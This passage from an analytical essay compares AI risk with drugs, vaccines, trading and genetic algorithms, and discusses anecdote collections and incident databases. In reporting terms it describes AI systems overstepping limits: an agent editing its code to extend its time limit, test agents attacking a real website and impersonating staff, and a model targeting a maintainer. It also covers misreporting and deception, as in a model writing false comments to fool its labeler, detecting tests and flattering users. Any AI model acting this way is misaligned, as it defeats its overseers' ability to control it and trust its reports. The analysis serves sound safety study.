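AI agents, like trading programs but unlike drugs, can act without a person's decision. Live vaccines and bees adapt after release, unlike most AI models. A single version of an AI model is widely used, whereas trading firms guard their rules, though funds with similar rules still got into trouble together in August 2007. Drugs, unlike most of the other technologies, need outside approval, but governments chose to require it after thalidomide and could do the same for other products.

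Generality separates AI from everything in the table except companies. It makes coverage much harder, because nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a general system, whereas NASA's engineers could do so for their antenna. But a narrow system can be dangerous too. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the example of one that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself onto them.

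No other product in the table is general, able to act on its own and in wide use as identical copies. This is close to the combination that Sienicki and Sienicki consider distinctive. But unique combinations are common even by chance. If coin tosses decided whether each of eight products had each of five properties, any given product would have a unique combination about 80% of the time. People who compare enough properties will nearly always find that AI is special. The combination deserves attention only if there is a separate reason to think it causes accidents. There is one here, because a fault in a general system can appear anywhere, and copying makes it appear in many places at once.

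### Whether understanding would be enough

Flint's strongest argument against search is about speed. According to *Search versus design*, people know how to automate search, so it improves with every increase in computing power, whereas design still depends on human effort. Developers can therefore build more and more things that work but that nobody can vouch for, and earn a lot of money by releasing them. Flint proposes automating design as well, so that it can compete with search.

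The other fields support this only in part. Understanding why the polio vaccine was unstable helped scientists engineer a better one. But Muir's hens became much safer without anyone tracing the genes, and CAST identified dangerous heart drugs by comparing death rates alone. Knight's staff could read every line of their program, but the accident still happened. Since Flint wrote, language models have also become able to write documented programs that people can check. This automates some design, although the models themselves are still products of search.

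Carlsmith agrees that opacity removes a safeguard that bridges and aircraft have, but he thinks a deeper barrier would remain even if people understood the mechanism. A system that reasons much better than people may consider options they would never think of. IBM's engineers built much of the chess computer Deep Blue by hand, yet they couldn't have predicted its next move against Garry Kasparov without running it. They could still be confident that it would try to win and would do nothing except play chess. This barrier is therefore most serious when people are unsure what a system is aiming for and the system can act in the wider world.

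Carlsmith adds that, unlike an aircraft, a sufficiently capable AI system might try to look safer than it is by behaving well in tests. He finds the closest parallel in computer security, where attackers plan around the defenders. Ofria's digital organisms got past a test without planning to, so the problem is not entirely new, but a system that could reason about its testers would be much harder to catch.

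He also compares a bridge with an engineered virus. When a bridge collapses, the damage does not spread, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to contain as it spreads. AI systems that sought power and copied themselves would be more like the virus, and people could not safely learn by making many errors. Bees and vaccine-derived polio are milder examples of things that are hard to contain once they spread. da Silva Candido and colleagues found that large polio outbreaks typically advanced about 2.3 kilometers a day, fast enough to outrun many vaccination campaigns. By contrast, AISI could end its July incident by stopping the runs.

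Carlsmith considers it an open question how much of older technologies' safety came from understanding and how much from experiment, especially in biology. The history of drugs and breeding suggests that experiment can achieve a great deal when failures stay small. It gives much less reason for confidence about products that spread by themselves.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have time to learn because new technology is adopted slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They listed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Complicated models are harder to test for every condition in which they will be used. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate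 in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is driving. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of real driving could go only a little further than the last without endangering people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other risky uses to develop in the same way. They argue that if a robot broke traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. They also see deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on throughout a system's use, with the help of AI.

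Waymo's record fits this argument well. The essay also notes that Uber sold its self-driving unit and that Cruise, another driverless-car company, fell behind after losing its license, so poor safety was bad for business. But the essay's discussion of social media limits the argument. It is much harder to tell whether a recommendation algorithm made a teenager unhappy than to see which company's car was in a crash, and neither markets nor regulators corrected the social media problem quickly. Staged trials did not keep rofecoxib out of wide use either.

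Slow adoption also protects people less once they depend on a product that its maker can change. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly distinguish making software available from getting people to use it. But OpenAI did not have to persuade anyone to adopt the flattering version of GPT-4o, because people who already used and trusted the previous version received it as an update.

Users' caution does not protect bystanders either. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 targeted a software maintainer who had not adopted the model. In such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defenses outside the model, such as better computer security. Such a defense worked this time because the maintainer looked at the code and rejected it.

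## What past surprises can tell us about AI

Much of the evidence about genetic algorithms and trained AI comes from stories that researchers collected because they were surprising. These stories are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens. They also include only the failures that somebody noticed. Some of the ways people noticed them work less well on AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.

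### The collections

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for artificial evolution researchers. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers had long told each other these stories at conferences but seldom published them, because papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, and the bugs that spoiled earlier attempts were rarely relevant to the research question.

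The sequel by Dharna and colleagues, from August 2026, has 26 anecdotes from across AI research. The scientists involved documented 16 of them for the first time, and the others come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The collection mostly leaves out staged demonstrations, in which testers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone. Most of the researchers were working on something else when the behavior appeared, so it is harder to object that they provoked it.

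Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps a public list of specification gaming examples, to which anyone can submit. It started with 30 in April 2018 and had about 60 two years later (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). A copy from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines, not all of them examples. The three collections overlap, so adding up their totals would count some stories two or three times. Krakovna drew on earlier lists, including one of Lehman's, and she and Lehman both co-wrote the 2026 collection.

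Other collections record harm from AI in use. In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page was 1828. The database's director had counted 6,173 reports in May (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), a higher number because several reports can describe the same incident. In November, a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. That is about ten times the database's highest incident number, probably mostly because the two use different methods. The monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, and it finds them automatically in a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

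### What a collection can establish

One well-documented case refutes the claim that something can't happen. Varied cases also show that the failure isn't peculiar to one program or laboratory. Dharna and colleagues point out that very different search methods have found similar exploits. For example, an evolutionary search for ways to make a six-legged robot walk found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground. Years later, a simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning learned to slide along on its hips with its feet almost always in the air.

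To estimate how often such surprises happen, we would need to know how many experiments were run, including the uneventful ones, and nobody recorded that. We also don't know the total number of surprises. The 90 submissions to Lehman and colleagues would represent 180 surprises if researchers sent in half of those they had seen, or 9,000 if they sent in one in a hundred. People are also more likely to remember and submit a funny story than a dull one. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them, which would help but would still rely on people's own reports.

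Hindsight also distorts these stories. Lehman and colleagues warn that it leads people to underestimate how surprising the results were. In a case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. It now seems obvious that the reward should also have required the block to be the right way up, so the researchers look careless. But they did not know beforehand which of the many possible loopholes would matter.

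Incident databases can also reflect where their editors look. In one batch of 148 incidents from the AI Incident Database, at least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes this to the editor's search for earlier cases there, prompted by reports of fake videos around an election. It warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

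Many of the incidents are also not accidents in the sense used here. Scams, influence operations and fake sexual images account for 64 of the 148, and most of those involve deliberate misuse. McGregor recalls that the founders rejected the word "accidents" because it would not cover intended harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) makes clear that the database also records allegations without ruling on every one.

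Studies that start with a fixed set of attempts and count both successes and failures give better evidence about frequency. Qi and colleagues did this with GenProg's 105 defects, METR with o3's software tasks, and AISI with its 100 simulated scenarios. But the resulting rates apply only to the tasks the researchers chose.

### How people caught the surprises

People have caught surprising failures in four main ways:

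| How they caught it | What gave it away | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the result | Odd behavior or a suspiciously good score | Krcah's jumping creatures, Feldt's aircraft brake |
| Moving the product to reality or to new conditions | It stopped working | Thompson's circuit on another part of the chip |
| A staged trial | Harm or strange behavior on a small scale | Fialuridine, the fusion controller |
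| Use after release | Complaints, or a pattern of injuries | Thalidomide, the flattering GPT-4o |

In the anecdote collections, researchers usually found the problem by looking at what the system did. One team was training AI players for small battles in the game *StarCraft II*. Rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched a battle. The players had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

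Checking a suspicious result can also show that it is valid. Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system once produced a set of rules that seemed too small to do its job. His team expected to find a bug, but they tested every possible case and the rules were correct.

Like any collection of stories, the table leaves out failures that nobody caught. GenProg's bad patches counted as successful repairs until Qi and colleagues rechecked them. The record therefore makes these checks look more reliable than they are.

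### Which checks work on AI agents

Inspection gets harder as agents do more work. Dharna and colleagues argue that people can't manually inspect the volume and variety of exploits that more capable systems may find, and may be unable to judge work beyond their own expertise. Automated inspectors help with volume, but an agent's output can mislead them. In one experiment, a language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments that falsely described its simple code as needing advanced skills, and the second labeled the puzzles accordingly. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

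Inspectors of agents in general should likewise judge the work and its effects separately from the agent's own account of them. Many agents also write out their reasoning, which no drug or evolved circuit does, but it is still unclear how far people can trust that reasoning.

Moving a product into the real world exposes many tricks that work only in a simulator. In one experiment, a program learned to play the shooting game *Doom* inside a neural network's imitation of it. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. These moves exploited errors in the imitation and would have failed in the real game.

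This check still helps with robots, but it is much weaker for agents that work on computers, because their test environment and their workplace can have the same flaws. An automated research system called The AI Scientist tried to edit its code to extend its two-hour time limit. An agent could do the same in an ordinary office if it had permission to change the relevant file. Krakovna and colleagues add that a real traffic-routing system could have bugs and security holes that its designers never considered.

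Staged trials rely on a product behaving the same way in the trial as afterwards. Unlike a drug, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2024, Anthropic researchers testing Claude 3 Opus hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked a question about it. The model answered, then added that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention. This ability to detect tests makes it hard to trust the newer Claude models' low attack rates in AISI's scenarios.

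Trials of agents can also affect outsiders. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's faulty evaluations, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model had a live internet connection. In late October 2026, agents run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, according to the AI Incident Database. Disconnecting the test from the internet prevents this whether or not the agent believes it is in a simulation, while just telling the agent that it has no connection does not.

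Checks after release are in some ways stronger for AI than for drugs. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o about five days after its release began, whereas rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than five years. But a developer can withdraw a model this way only if it controls the running copies, so it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

### Evolution and the training of AI

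Some writers use human evolution to argue that heavily optimized AI will not want what its developers selected it for. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception. In 2022, Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities would suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behavior did not. He compared this to evolution, which produced people who can go to the Moon but don't care about spreading their genes.

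Steven Byrnes objects in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that this analogy compares the wrong things. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Evolution involved two levels of search. Natural selection changed the genome over many generations, and the genome built a brain that learned during one lifetime. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, so programmers would take the place of evolution and training would correspond to a lifetime of learning.

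One of his reasons is that a search over learning algorithms takes a lot of compute, because it has to train each candidate before scoring it. Thompson tested 250,000 candidates, and fully training that many would take 250,000 times the compute of one training run. Smaller or shorter runs would reduce this a great deal. AlphaEvolve has already evolved programs that themselves search, so the two-level structure exists in AI, but developers don't produce the main models this way.

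Quintin Pope makes a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). For most of human history, nearly everything people learned died with them, because genes don't store it. Culture then let learning accumulate across generations, much faster than natural selection could respond. Pope thinks this explains the sudden growth in human abilities, and that AI training has no similar bottleneck, because gradient descent directly adjusts the network that does the learning.

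Pope also argues elsewhere that each person learns from scratch, so ancient and modern humans are separately trained systems, not one trained system in two environments. Someone who loves ice cream has learned to love it by eating it.

These are good reasons not to predict a sudden leap in AI just because humans had one. They don't show that a leap is impossible, and an AI system that kept learning by itself after training would have more in common with human culture. Byrnes still thinks that the kind of AGI he expects would be dangerous, for reasons that don't depend on the comparison with humans.

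Neither objection seriously weakens the evidence from genetic algorithms. Most evolved circuits, walking styles and software patches don't learn during their "lifetime", so the search acts directly on the thing that people use, as gradient descent does. CoastRunners shows that a badly chosen score can cause the same problem without evolution.

An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune is an exception, because it had two levels. They evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the winning networks did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward and ignored which food was presented. Byrnes's objection applies here, though the networks' behavior was an ordinary case of poor coverage.

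Other surprises depend on mutation, so we shouldn't assume they will occur in AI training. For instance, evolved programs often fill up with useless code, which makes random changes less likely to hit a part that matters. Bloated programs therefore have more offspring that still work. Gradient descent doesn't make randomly altered copies, so useless code doesn't provide this advantage.

### Selection among AI systems

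Dan Hendrycks uses evolution differently in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument concerns competition between finished AI systems, so the objections about training don't apply to it. Natural selection requires only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions as companies and armed forces copy whatever works best. Competition would then favor systems that deceive people, gain power and protect themselves.

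Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* (2024) that meeting the minimum conditions isn't enough. Selection becomes less like selection in the wild when intelligent people direct it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can favor docile animals. Even a ruthless market might select obedient AI, because customers want it. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

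Genetic algorithms provide evidence about both situations. In most of them, a person chooses the score used for selection, much as a breeder chooses which traits to select for. Their record suggests that domestication is less reliable than Boudry and Friederich's comparison implies. Breeders can select only for the docility they observe, and organisms may behave differently when they aren't being observed. Ofria's organisms, for example, copied themselves slowly only while he was testing them.

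Tom Ray's Tierra, from 1990, is closer to the feral case. Its small programs were not scored; they copied themselves and competed for processor time and memory. Ray expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but the first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites that used other programs' code to copy themselves. In later runs, some programs stole processor time from the parasites. Nobody had selected for either behavior. But Tierra's programs were confined to a virtual machine, and its results provide little evidence about how likely AI systems are to escape human supervision in the first place.
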